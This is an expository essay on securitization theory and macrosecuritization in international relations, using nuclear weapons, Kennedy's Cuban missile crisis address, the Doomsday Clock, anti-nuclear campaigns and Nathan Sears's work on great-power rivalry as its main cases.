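# Nuclear weapons as the paradigm case in macrosecuritization theory

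## What does it mean to say that a threat has been "securitized"?

Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, describes how leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would rule out. The British scholar Barry Buzan and the Danish scholar Ole Wæver developed it with colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen from the late 1980s, which is why their approach is called the "Copenhagen School". Their early studies dealt mostly with states and nations. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver added macrosecuritization, in which the thing presented as threatened is larger than a state, up to humankind as a whole. Nuclear weapons are the paradigm case. A large nuclear war would endanger people everywhere, yet governments have mostly handled the weapons as a danger that one country poses to another.

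The theory grew out of a dispute over the word "security". During the 1980s many researchers wanted to extend the term from the military defence of the state to the environment, welfare and the needs of individuals. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that such a broad concept would cover everything politically desirable and so identify nothing in particular. Using the word for these areas would also encourage the state to take charge of them, because it has long been associated with threat and defence. Wæver proposed to study what speakers accomplish when they call something a security problem.

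### The elements of a securitization

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances are actions, or "speech acts". A person who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise. Wæver treated saying "security" as a speech act too. An official who applies the word to a development claims a special right to stop it by any means necessary.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave this account its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The *securitizing actor* is whoever declares that something faces an existential threat. This is usually a minister, a government or a senior officer, since few others can expect people to act on such a declaration. The *referent object* is the thing under threat, and it must have a legitimate claim to survive. It is usually a state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or the planet's climate. An *existential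 threat* endangers the referent object's continued existence. For a state, Wæver took this to mean its existence as a sovereign unit, because a state that has lost its sovereignty can no longer settle any other question for itself. The threat therefore takes priority over every other issue.

The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a public, a legislature or other governments. If they accept the claim, *extraordinary measures* become legitimate, including secrecy, the suspension of rights and the use of force. Until they do, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

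The 1998 book also distinguishes securitized issues from politicized ones. A politicized issue is part of public policy: governments spend money on it, parties argue about it, and the usual procedures apply. Securitization removes the issue from that debate. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an entry on the theory, illustrates the difference by comparing terrorism with road accidents, which kill many more people each year. Societies accept traffic deaths as a fact of life, whereas since September 2001 governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

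Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary bargaining. Wæver generally preferred it because he thought appeals to "security" strengthen whoever already holds power. The idea came from the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated most contact with the West as a threat to their survival, so dissidents and Western supporters of détente, the policy of easing East-West tension, looked for changes that would not set off that response. As Wæver tells it, these regimes had weathered earlier crises because a new leader could always restore order by invoking the system's survival, but this failed in 1989 because nobody in the elite wanted to do it.

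In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Hansen compared applied studies and showed that issues can stop being treated as emergencies in very different ways. Governments may resolve the underlying conflict and return the matter to open debate. They may only stabilize the conflict, as détente did, which leaves it able to flare up again. A new threat may replace the old one, or the people at risk may drop out of public discussion. Hansen also considers securitizations so settled that nobody needs to argue for them. These are harder to undo because there is no new claim for an audience to reject. Nuclear forces fit this description well, since submarine patrols continue for decades without a speech to justify each one.

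### Kennedy's address of 22 October 1962

In mid-October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Soviet arms on the island were already a politicized issue, and Republicans were using them against President John F. Kennedy's administration in that autumn's congressional campaign. On the evening of 22 October, Kennedy spoke to the country on television and radio and turned the politicized issue into a securitized one.

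Kennedy was the securitizing actor, speaking from the office best placed to make such a claim. The main referent object was the United States, together with the rest of the Western Hemisphere. The existential threat was a nuclear strike from the Cuban sites, and Kennedy argued that a nation could be in "maximum peril" before anyone had fired a weapon. The audience included the American public, whom he was addressing; congressional leaders, whom he had briefed shortly beforehand; and the Organization of American States, the regional body of the hemisphere's governments, which he asked for support. The extraordinary measure was a naval "quarantine" to stop offensive weapons from reaching Cuba. Officials chose that word because a blockade is an act of war.

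Kennedy's speech also has the plot that securitizing speeches tend to share. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, identifies this plot in President François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of November 2015, which describes an enemy who attacks France for what it is, a point of no return beyond which delay is impossible, and a way out through border controls and a state of emergency. Kennedy based his point of no return on a lesson from the 1930s, that unchecked aggression ends in war. His way out was the quarantine, with further military action to follow if the Soviet Union did not withdraw the missiles. The Organization of American States endorsed the quarantine the next day, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

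Kennedy added that the United States would answer any missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". This is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is believable only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, so states build second-strike forces, such as missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. When both sides have such forces, neither can escape destruction by striking first.

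Kennedy also warned of a wider danger, "worldwide nuclear war", and urged Khrushchev to step back from "the abyss of destruction". But the measures he announced were directed against a rival on behalf of the United States and its neighbours.

### Why the middle level dominates

The Copenhagen School expected most securitization to happen at what it calls the middle level, the scale of states, nations and similar groups, which lies between the individual and the international system as a whole. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver restate the two reasons for this. Political groups find it easy to cast one another as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims made on behalf of individuals or of everyone.

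The first reason comes from Wæver's view of security as a contest of wills. He argued that the field historically took shape around states challenging each other's sovereignty. Its model was war, in which one side tries to impose its will, the other resists, and the outcome decides whether the loser still counts as an independent unit. A rival makes a security claim easy to explain and believe, and also defines who "we" are. By the same reasoning, Wæver argued that environmental damage fits awkwardly into security language because people rarely intend it. Nuclear war also fits awkwardly when it is seen as a danger to the species. Governments do aim the weapons at each other, but hardly anyone wants the extinction that might follow, and anyone humankind might blame is part of humankind.

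The second reason is that a speaker for humanity has no common government to address or to carry out the measures. Kennedy could call on a navy, a Congress and a public that recognized his authority. A speaker for humanity must persuade many governments separately, each of which answers to its own people and is concerned with its own enemies. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, attributes the weakness of appeals on behalf of the species partly to the lack of a supranational authority. The paper also quotes Buzan and Wæver's summary that people did try to make all humankind a referent object, most notably through the fear of nuclear annihilation, but that the system level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale".

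In 1995 Wæver wrote that the concept of security "refers to the state", which nearly settles by definition whether states dominate security. If security is the practice that states developed for dealing with each other, it is no discovery that they dominate it. The later version of the argument is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. It allows humankind as a referent object and predicts only that claims on humankind's behalf will usually lose to national ones. Buzan and Wæver left open that this might change with international circumstances.

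### When has a securitization failed?

Scholars have not agreed on what makes a securitization successful, so any claim that securitizations on behalf of humankind "usually lose" depends on the test used. Wæver's 1995 chapter defines a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one. In the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a declaration is only a "securitizing move" until its audience accepts it. Many applied studies look instead for emergency measures that governments took.

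*‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), a literature review by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, finds the criteria for acceptance vague. According to the 1998 book, the claim must gain enough "resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures. This leaves open how a researcher would recognize resonance and whether anyone has to take the measures. Different audiences may also disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament. Drawing on work by Paul Roe, the review distinguishes the public's moral support from a legislature's formal mandate. Kennedy had much less trouble getting either, since Congress had passed a resolution on Cuba weeks earlier.

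Emergency measures are no more reliable as a test. Governments can change policy by degrees, and they can impose harsh security practices through ordinary laws, as with the waiting zones where airports hold some arriving travellers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka also note that Buzan and Wæver consider the relevant audiences in macrosecuritization very difficult or even impossible to identify. If so, it is hard to claim that the case made on humanity's behalf failed to persuade.

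The dispute reflects a disagreement about what the theory is for. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori 2025) describes two camps. "Philosophical" readers, including Wæver and Vuori, focus on what a speaker does *in* saying something, which Austin called the illocutionary act. In their view, a securitizing speaker changes rights and duties by claiming permissions and asking others to recognize them. "Sociological" readers, of whom Thierry Balzacq is the best known, focus on what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as fear, agreement or obedience, which is the perlocutionary effect. They think the outcome depends on the setting, the audience's disposition and the power each side brings to the exchange.

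Kennedy's address contained both kinds of act. By announcing the quarantine, he claimed a right to stop ships on the high seas, and the allied governments could recognize that claim by a vote. In Vuori's analysis, deterrence is perlocutionary because no convention can make an opponent feel deterred, so whether Kennedy's vow of retaliation deterred anyone depended on Khrushchev.

Vuori would distinguish whether the speaker completed the act from whether the act served its purpose. On this view, a change in behaviour cannot be the criterion of a successful securitization, and even a rejected claim alters the setting for the next one. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, makes the sociological objection that the original framework looks only at dominant speakers and the moment they intervene, and so misses much of how people come to see something as a danger. Wæver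 replies that if social context explains everything, nobody is responsible for having securitized anything. Both complaints have some merit, but the sociological questions are hard to avoid in a long historical case such as the bomb, because the task is to explain why some claims moved governments and others did not. Without a shared test, scholars have applied the theory in what Stritzel (2007) complained was a range of contradictory ways.

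Whether nuclear weapons count as successfully securitized can depend on how success is measured. If scientists warn that the bomb endangers all of humankind and much of the public agrees, but governments go on building bombs, the scientists have completed the speech act and one audience has accepted it, but no extraordinary measure has followed. A researcher who counts speeches or public opinion will record a success, while one who counts state action will record a failure. They will also look for different causes. If the public was never convinced, the message or the messenger may be at fault, but if the public was convinced and governments did not act, the explanation has to lie with the governments and their rivalries. A graded scale at least allows for partial outcomes. The one by Georgios Karyotis and colleagues, which Vuori reports, runs from overwhelming failure through precarious,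 conflicted and durable success to overwhelming success, and it separates political success from programmatic success.

### Whether the threat is real

The classic theory explains how people come to treat something as an existential threat and deliberately leaves aside whether it is one. This does not imply that dangers are imaginary. Wæver accepted that a government facing a foreign army needs the strength to resist it, whatever anyone says. But he argued that the danger alone does not determine the political response, and that whoever chooses to describe an issue as a matter of survival is responsible for that choice.

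Classic securitization theory does not judge whether a threat is real. This is a minor limitation in studies of immigration, a common subject, because much of the alleged threat lies in how people describe it. It is a more serious limitation for nuclear war, because a warhead destroys a city whether or not an audience has accepted any claim about it. A researcher who keeps strictly to the classic theory can record that governments disregarded a warning on behalf of humankind, but has no grounds for calling this a mistake. Rita Floyd, who criticizes the Copenhagen School on this point, therefore holds that securitization is justified only if the existential threat is real. Lewis-Jones applies this idea to deterrence and argues that its defenders conflate symbolic threats to the state with the physical threat of annihilation.

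That correction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a threat should be framed as a danger to the nation or to humanity. The missiles in Cuba were real, and so was the risk of a war that would have killed people far beyond the United States and the Soviet Union. Two governments can agree on what the weapons do and still disagree on whether the remedy is a stronger second-strike force or joint restraint.

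## How did Buzan and Wæver describe the contest over the bomb?

Buzan and Wæver came to nuclear weapons while filling a gap in their own theory. In *Regions and Powers* (2003) they had divided the world into regions whose states worry mainly about their neighbours, and they considered these regional patterns the most important since the end of the Cold War. That emphasis soon looked too narrow, because the United States was asking governments everywhere to join its "Global War on Terrorism" and environmental campaigners were describing a threat to the whole planet. In the 2009 article *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver conceded that they had been working with "an egotistical model of security", in which each state looks after its own survival. The model was usually close to reality, but it could not account for periods like the Cold War, when a single conflict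 shaped security policy almost everywhere.

Buzan and Wæver revised only the scale of the theory. Dalaqua (2011) notes in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, a master's thesis on campaigners against nuclear weapons, that Buzan and Wæver put off answering their critics until later books. A macrosecuritization has the same elements as any other securitization, but its actor also aims to "incorporate and coordinate" many smaller securitizations under it. Its referent object must be larger than a state, though it need not include everyone. "The free world", for which American presidents spoke during the Cold War, was a group of countries that resembled a very large nation in having a common enemy.

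Buzan and Wæver use the East-West conflict as their main example and discuss the movement against nuclear weapons only briefly, so their theory is easiest to follow by starting with the two blocs.

### Three scales

Buzan and Wæver compare macrosecuritizations with other securitizations on three scales. The *level of the referent object* runs from the individual through groups, states and civilizations to the international system and the whole globe. *Comprehensiveness* is how far a securitization extends across sectors, the Copenhagen School's term for the military, political, economic, societal and environmental areas of security. A "niche" securitization stays within a narrow area, a "partial" one covers more, and an "inclusive" one extends across the sectors generally. *Degree of support* is how far the relevant audiences accept the claim. Buzan and Wæver admit in a footnote that nobody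 can strictly measure any of these, but they think careful reasoning can place a case on each scale.

During the Cold War, Western governments held that communism threatened the free world, and Soviet leaders held that imperialism threatened the socialist camp. Both referent objects were much larger than a state but smaller than humankind. Both claims were inclusive, because they gave officials reasons to restrict trade, vet civil servants and ban political parties as well as to build up armies. Both had wide support, although American or Soviet power did not guarantee it. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), cites research on Indonesia, where people already spoke of "bad elements" who endangered the social order, so anti-communists could easily add socialists to that category. After 2001, the American campaign against terrorism did not take hold there in the same way, even though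 its supporters also appealed to local traditions.

For Buzan and Wæver, the degree of support determines whether a macrosecuritization is powerful, but not whether something counts as one. A claim on behalf of all humankind still counts if most governments ignore it, which is the only reason the movement against nuclear weapons has a place in the theory. The drawback is that the category is very broad, because anyone who declares the planet to be in danger has at least attempted a macrosecuritization. Buzan and Wæver suggest judging a claim's power indirectly, by its effect on other securitizations.

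### Four kinds of universalism

Macrosecuritizations take a lot of effort, because the actor must persuade audiences in many countries, with different histories and fears, and must use political capital to keep them persuaded. Buzan and Wæver argue that a universalist belief, one that claims to hold for everybody, makes this easier by giving scattered audiences a common identity and a common idea of what threatens them. They distinguish four kinds of universalist belief, and Vuori gives examples of them.

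| Universalism | Central claim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | One way of life is best for all people, and all can adopt it | Marxism, Christianity |
| Exclusive | One group has superior rights over the rest of humanity | Nazism, Japan's pan-Asian imperial doctrine |
| Existing order | Something endangers institutions on which all states rely | Transnational groups that undermine state sovereignty |
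| Physical threat | Something endangers humanity or the planet physically | Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics |

Liberal democracy and communism were both inclusive universalisms. Each side offered its way of life to the whole world, so it could present the other as an obstacle to the future of humankind as well as a military rival. But the two beliefs united their followers differently. Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies readily recognize one another as the same kind of state, whereas a communist state tends to see itself as the only true representative of communism. The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union, which became open in the 1960s, fits this pattern.

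The movement against nuclear weapons relied on a physical threat universalism, pointing to the weapons' unequalled destructive power and indiscriminate effects. People could agree with it without changing their religion or politics. In 1962 Khrushchev asked an American peace envoy what difference it would make, once the bombs fell, whether people were communists, Catholics or capitalists: "Who could tell us apart?" He was leading one of the two blocs at the time, so a statesman could apparently accept the physical claim and still act on the ideological one. Shared vulnerability is also a weak basis for a common identity, because it does not by itself give people the membership, discipline and programme for governing that the communist parties had.

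### The security constellation

A security constellation is the pattern of securitizations that depend on one another, across all levels and sectors. Buzan and Wæver suggest that the idea goes back to the sociologist Norbert Elias, who used "figuration" for the webs of dependence that people form. Vuori distinguishes horizontal links from vertical ones. Officials make a horizontal link when, for instance, they treat migration as though it were as dangerous as terrorism, and a vertical link when they give a local dispute worldwide importance. A powerful macrosecuritization can become, in Buzan and Wæver's phrase, "the interpretive framework for other securitisations".

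Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad trace one chain of vertical links in *Greenland in Arctic Security*. The confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact led to the establishment of Thule Air Base in Greenland. The American presence meant that Denmark no longer had full sovereignty over the island. Authorities also forced the Inughuit people to relocate, which threatened their identity as a community and the livelihoods of their hunting households. The referent object changed at each step, from an alliance to a state, a people and a household, although the Inughuit had no part in the original confrontation.

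Such links also have drawbacks for governments. Vuori notes that accepting or refusing another actor's macrosecuritization shows which side a government is on, and that it can influence policy even when the government agrees about the threat but rejects the proposed remedy.

Securitizations that depend on one another in this way can also collapse together. Buzan and Wæver describe the end of the Cold War as "a massive act of macrodesecuritisation". The two ideological claims had sustained each other, since each side could cite the other's hostility as proof. When leaders stopped treating the opposing system as a threat to survival, the constellation those claims had organized also disappeared. This description extends Wæver's earlier account of 1989 from the elites of Eastern Europe to both blocs.

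### A minority macrosecuritization

Vuori counts four macrosecuritizations in the 2009 article: the Cold War, the war on terrorism, climate change and the anti-nuclear movement. Buzan and Wæver attribute the anti-nuclear claim mainly to "oppositional civil society groups". Dalaqua points out that this was new. Their earlier books had mentioned the securitization of nuclear weapons only where a state was the securitizing actor and the threat was that a particular country would acquire the bomb. The 2009 article treated activists as securitizing actors and the weapons themselves as the threat.

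The claim scores high on two of the scales. Its referent object was humankind, and it was inclusive, because campaigners connected the danger of superpower war with other concerns, such as the environmental damage from weapons tests. But far fewer people and governments supported it than supported the claims of the two blocs, so Buzan and Wæver call it a "durable and in some ways influential minority macrosecuritisation", with active followers around the world.

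Whether "inclusive" is the right word depends on what comprehensiveness means. Dalaqua takes it to mean the extent to which a macrosecuritization actually reaches and structures securitizations in different sectors, and a claim with little official support can hardly have structured much. Vuori applies comprehensiveness to the claimed threat itself, so a claim can be inclusive even if nobody acts on it. Vuori's reading suits the anti-nuclear movement better, and it separates the breadth of a claim from its success.

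Buzan and Wæver conclude that the movement had some success on proliferation, the spread of the weapons to more countries, but failed to achieve abolition. Governments came to see proliferation as a threat and agreed on arms control measures and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to prevent it. But the movement did not persuade the governments that mattered to outlaw and eliminate the weapons they had.

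It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the movement. Buzan and Wæver write that governments acted on proliferation partly from a genuine fear that more nuclear states would make nuclear war more likely, and partly because the two superpowers wanted to preserve their status and military lead. Limits on proliferation addressed both concerns, while abolition would have addressed only the first. The anti-nuclear claim thus prevailed where it matched what the strongest states wanted for themselves. An analyst who judges the claim's power by its effects, as the article recommends, could easily credit activists with something the superpowers would have done anyway.

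In their 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver describe a claim on behalf of humankind competing with two other universal claims, each backed by governments, alliances and armed forces. The political scientist Nathan Sears later simplified this into a two-sided contest between securitizing humanity and securitizing the nation, and Lewis-Jones uses the same framing to set nuclear deterrence against a securitization of humanity. The two-sided version is clearer, but it can hide that many supporters of the Western and Soviet arsenals believed they were protecting a way of life for everyone.

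China's response shows another difficulty with the idea of a minority claim addressed to everyone. Mao Zedong rejected the claim's central premise, saying at a conference in Moscow in 1957 that a nuclear war might in an extreme case kill half of humankind but that the other half would remain. In the 1960s Chinese officials considered it reactionary to warn that nuclear war would destroy the world, so in Vuori's analysis they treated the anti-nuclear claim itself as a security problem. They had a practical motive, since China had no second-strike force yet and dwelling on the bomb's effects might have demoralized the population. Yet Chinese governments have long called for abolition. Mao objected to the weapons as tools of imperialism, and later governments have spoken of the common interests of humankind without describing the weapons as a threat to its existence. A government's support for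 abolition is therefore poor evidence that it has accepted the claim made on humanity's behalf.

The end of the Cold War offered a rough test of whether the East-West conflict had kept that claim in the minority. If it had, support for the claim should have grown afterwards, but the movement's capacity to mobilize people fell greatly in the 1990s. Many supporters had probably feared a war between the superpowers more than the weapons themselves, and they relaxed when that war became unlikely. The sociologist David Meyer observes that public attention to nuclear weapons has risen and fallen since the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, and that an issue's prominence need not reflect its urgency. On this view the claim lasted because a few people kept making it between periods of wider alarm.

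Dalaqua criticizes Buzan and Wæver for discussing the movement only in the context of the Cold War. Their article appeared in April 2009, the same month that President Barack Obama gave a speech in Prague committing the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, four former American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for the same goal in *The Wall Street Journal*. Politicians of that rank do not belong to an oppositional civil society group, and Buzan and Wæver write little about what happens when people who have held power take up such a claim.

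### The Doomsday Clock

The most familiar claim on behalf of the world comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Eugene Rabinowitch and Hyman Goldsmith founded in 1945 with the encouragement of scientists who had worked on the bomb. Since 1947 its Doomsday Clock has represented how close humanity is to catastrophe as a number of minutes before midnight. Rabinowitch set the clock until his death in 1973. A board of experts now sets it in consultation with the magazine's sponsors, who include many Nobel laureates.

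Vuori's *A Timely Prophet?* (2010) traced the resets of the Doomsday Clock and treated them as securitizing and desecuritizing moves with a global referent object. The scientists' written arguments appeal to reason, while the clock appeals to emotion. Vuori concludes that an image can help or hinder a securitization. But it is difficult to see how an image without "anchorage", the words that fix its meaning, could create a securitization that institutions had not already established.

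The clock's designer, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 for aesthetic reasons. The same setting was good news in 1960, when Rabinowitch moved the clock back from two minutes, where it had stood since the superpowers acquired hydrogen bombs, but bad news in 1968, when the clock moved forward from twelve. Readers needed the accompanying statement to know whether to feel relieved or alarmed. The scientists chose the setting furthest from midnight, seventeen minutes, in 1991, so they joined in the desecuritization that ended the Cold War.

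The Doomsday Clock's referent object is global, but the people who set it belong to a particular place, and IDSA's *The Doomsday Clock and Existential Risks* (2026), a paper from an Indian defence research institute, finds a tilt towards the West. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, but the clock moved only in 1953, after the Soviet Union had one too, and Rabinowitch's statement that year warned of midnight for Western civilization. The timing can be explained in a less partisan way, since two rivals with hydrogen bombs are more dangerous than one. The wording is harder to excuse, because it shrank the referent object from humankind to one of the two camps. One would expect a strong constellation to have this effect even on its critics.

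The clock also did not move towards midnight for the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963, after the superpowers and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests, Rabinowitch moved it back to twelve minutes to midnight. The magazine later explained that the crisis had demonstrated restraint at the brink. That is one possible lesson, but anyone relying on the clock would have seen no sign of the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War. A magazine cover could hardly have kept up with a crisis that lasted less than two weeks, so the clock is better read as a record of how its keepers judged a period than as an alarm.

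On 27 January 2026 the *Bulletin* set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its nuclear reasons included the war in Ukraine, the modernization of the Russian, Chinese and American arsenals, and the approaching end of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which lapsed nine days later. The board also cited climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and artificial intelligence. It added climate change to its reasoning in 2007 and emerging technologies in 2015, so the claim has become more comprehensive on Buzan and Wæver's scale.

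In 1963 or 1972 the two superpowers could move the clock away from midnight by signing a treaty, but it now covers so much that no single agreement could address everything on the list. At less than two minutes to midnight, the clock also has little room left to show further deterioration. DT Next's *Mobilising fear*, a 2026 opinion piece, goes further and argues that the clock has outlived its usefulness.

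### The campaign for a nuclear weapons convention

Dalaqua studied people who addressed governments directly. In the mid-1990s activists drafted a model nuclear weapons convention, a treaty to prohibit and eliminate the weapons, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations General Assembly in 1997. In 2007 organizations of physicians, lawyers and scientists published an updated version as *Securing our Survival*, a title that refers to both the threat and the "we" in danger. Campaigners launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons the same year.

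The study covers 1997 to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dalaqua collected written statements, documents and video recordings of presentations that selected organizations gave to the General Assembly and the treaty's review meetings. Dalaqua used discourse analysis, the close study of how texts represent a subject, at three levels proposed by Balzacq: the agents who speak, the acts they perform, and the context that strengthens or weakens them.

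Dalaqua also used Mark Salter's division of audiences into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, and focused on the elite one. Only national leaders and state representatives could begin negotiations on a convention, so their refusal would matter most. This avoids a weakness of many studies, which treat "the audience" as a single body. It also makes success as difficult as possible, since this audience included the governments that would have to give up the weapons.

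Dalaqua found that the campaigners closely followed the usual plot of a securitizing speech, presenting disarmament under a convention as the way out. Although they did not obtain the convention, Dalaqua judges the approach useful because the alarming language gave the organizations a loud voice in military affairs and helped put disarmament on decision-makers' agenda. This judgment draws on Vuori's earlier argument that some securitizing speakers want to raise an issue with those who could take emergency measures, rather than get permission for such measures.

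The evidence that the campaign failed is stronger than the evidence that raising alarm helped it. Anyone can check that governments did not negotiate the convention. To show that alarm won the campaigners a hearing, Dalaqua would need to compare their campaign with a similar one that did not raise alarm. The organizations also had expertise, official access to the meetings and, after 2007, the support of prominent former officials, any of which could have gained them attention. The material comes mostly from the campaigners, so it shows more about how they built their case than about why governments declined it.

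Kennedy could send the navy in October 1962, but the campaigners and the *Bulletin* could only announce a danger and ask others to act, often the people who controlled the weapons. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori adds a legal reason for this weakness. Legal systems normally provide for national emergencies, and officials gain additional powers when someone entitled to declare one does so. Global emergencies generally have no such legal basis. When international bodies declare a climate emergency, for example, they acknowledge that the threat is serious, but officials do not automatically receive new powers. Someone who speaks for humankind can therefore convince thousands of people without changing what any government may or must do.

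Scientists and physicians gain some advantages from having no army. Vuori describes a state that claims to speak for humanity as bidding for major-power status, which gives its rivals a reason to resist. Scientists and physicians attract less suspicion, though the *Bulletin* has not escaped it entirely. They can also repeat their claim for decades with little political risk, whereas a government that declares an emergency and then does nothing loses credibility. But the same freedom makes their claim easier to ignore, because nobody expects them to act on it.

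Speakers without armies can also change what they ask governments to protect. Vuori judges that campaigners did better when they made a humanitarian argument about the harm nuclear weapons do to people than when they appealed to the survival of the species or of civilization. The humanitarian argument contributed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

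## Why, according to Nathan Sears, do great powers fail to act for humanity?

Campaigners on behalf of humankind have persuaded many people and many smaller states, but not the governments that own nuclear weapons. In his University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states do not find the will and resources to remove dangers that could end human civilization. He concluded that the most powerful states come to fear one another more than they fear the danger they share.

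Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, the introduction to a memorial forum in *Global Policy*. Five months later he died in a fire in Montreal, aged 35, while attending his field's main annual conference. He had hoped to turn the dissertation into a book, and colleagues have since debated its argument.

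### Existential security

The theory developed out of two earlier articles. In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears proposed a policy framework for "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. The two existing frameworks were national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individuals from harms such as hunger and violence. Sears thought that neither could deal with a threat to the whole species and that national security could make such a threat worse. In an arms race, for example, each government protects its country by adding to the weapons that endanger everyone.

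Existential security has the same parts as a national security doctrine. In Sears's definition, the referent object is humankind, the core value is its survival, and the main dangers are human-made. Protection comes from mutual restraint, resilience and what he called comprehensive capabilities, and planning extends over generations. The actors are nation states and global political institutions, so the framework relies on the governments whose behavior it is meant to change.

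In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), Sears gave a historical argument for abandoning the national framework. It resembles Marx's account of economic history, in which new productive technology makes old property relations unworkable. Sears argued that the "forces of destruction" available in a given period determine which "modes of protection" can work, and with them which political units and security doctrines are viable. Armies and alliances could protect a society when an enemy had to defeat them before destroying it. Thermonuclear missiles made that unnecessary. A government can now have the stronger forces and still lose most of its population, and a large war would also affect countries that took no part in it. Sears concluded that national survival depends on the survival of humanity.

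The physical part of this argument is hard to dispute, since no existing defence would protect a country from a full-scale nuclear attack. It is less clear that national security policy no longer keeps states alive. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, and supporters of deterrence credit the weapons. In *Existential security*, a critique with the same main title as Sears's first article, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask: is national security really obsolete, "or do we only wish it to be so"?

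Hobson and Corry also question whether "security" can be transferred from the state to the species. Sears assumed that its logic, protection from threats to survival, is the same for any referent object. They reply that the modern concept took shape around 1940, when governments, above all the American one, began replacing ministries of war with institutions of "national security". It still has the division between "us" and "them" it acquired then. A security policy for humankind could therefore become national security practice on a planetary scale, controlled by the states that already dominate the international order.

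Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions survival as a goal. Scholars usually treat it as the obvious starting point of nuclear politics, but in the thermonuclear age survival has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation. This objection applies to Sears's framework as much as to national security, because both aim at survival and differ only in whether it is humanity's or the nation's.

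In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute, Belfield (2023), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recalls a September 2020 exchange in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" Sears admitted that his own work had been "papering-over difference" between communities that may fear different things and imagine different remedies.

### Two ways to frame the same weapon

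The dissertation tries to explain why states do not do what the 2020 article recommends. In its abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears describes two conflicting "security narratives". Each one specifies what is in danger, where the danger comes from and what to do about it.

| | Humanity securitization | National securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humankind | The nation |
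| Source of threat | The weapon or technology, whoever holds it | A rival state that might gain the advantage |
| Measures called for | Mutual restraint, shared control, limits on sovereignty | Superior or at least equal power, deterrence, secrecy |

Both framings can start from the same facts. A physicist's estimate of how many people a hydrogen bomb would kill can support either banning the bomb or building it before an enemy does. The measures the two framings call for are much harder to combine. Shared control requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, and national securitization gives officials a reason to keep them out.

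### From framing to failure

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers extraordinary action as a way to survive, but states don't respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. Sears thus judged success by state action, one of the competing tests.

The definition also requires a judgment about whether the danger has actually fallen, which classic securitization theory avoids. This lets Sears say that governments made a mistake, but it combines whether they were persuaded with whether their measures reduced the danger. If governments accepted the warning and took drastic measures, but chose the wrong ones, that would count as a failure of securitization even though the persuasion had worked.

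Sears's causal argument begins with the lack of a world authority, which means that any warning on behalf of humankind has to go through governments. In another paper, whose abstract also appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he suggested that the lack of such an authority might explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations, because intelligent species may acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build institutions that can prevent it.

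Among governments, the great powers matter most because they control most of the dangerous capabilities. If a hundred smaller states renounce nuclear weapons, the existing arsenals stay the same size. Sears once proposed defining a great power as a state whose own capabilities threaten humanity's existence. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence and found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified. The definition suits the present better than the beginning of the nuclear age. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so by this test there were no great powers.

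The prevailing framing among the great powers affects whether they can agree. Sears claimed only that humanity securitization "can open space" for consensus. Governments that share a fear of the weapon must still settle who inspects whom and who disarms first. When national securitization prevails, each government puts its own power ahead of addressing the common danger, and the effort fails.

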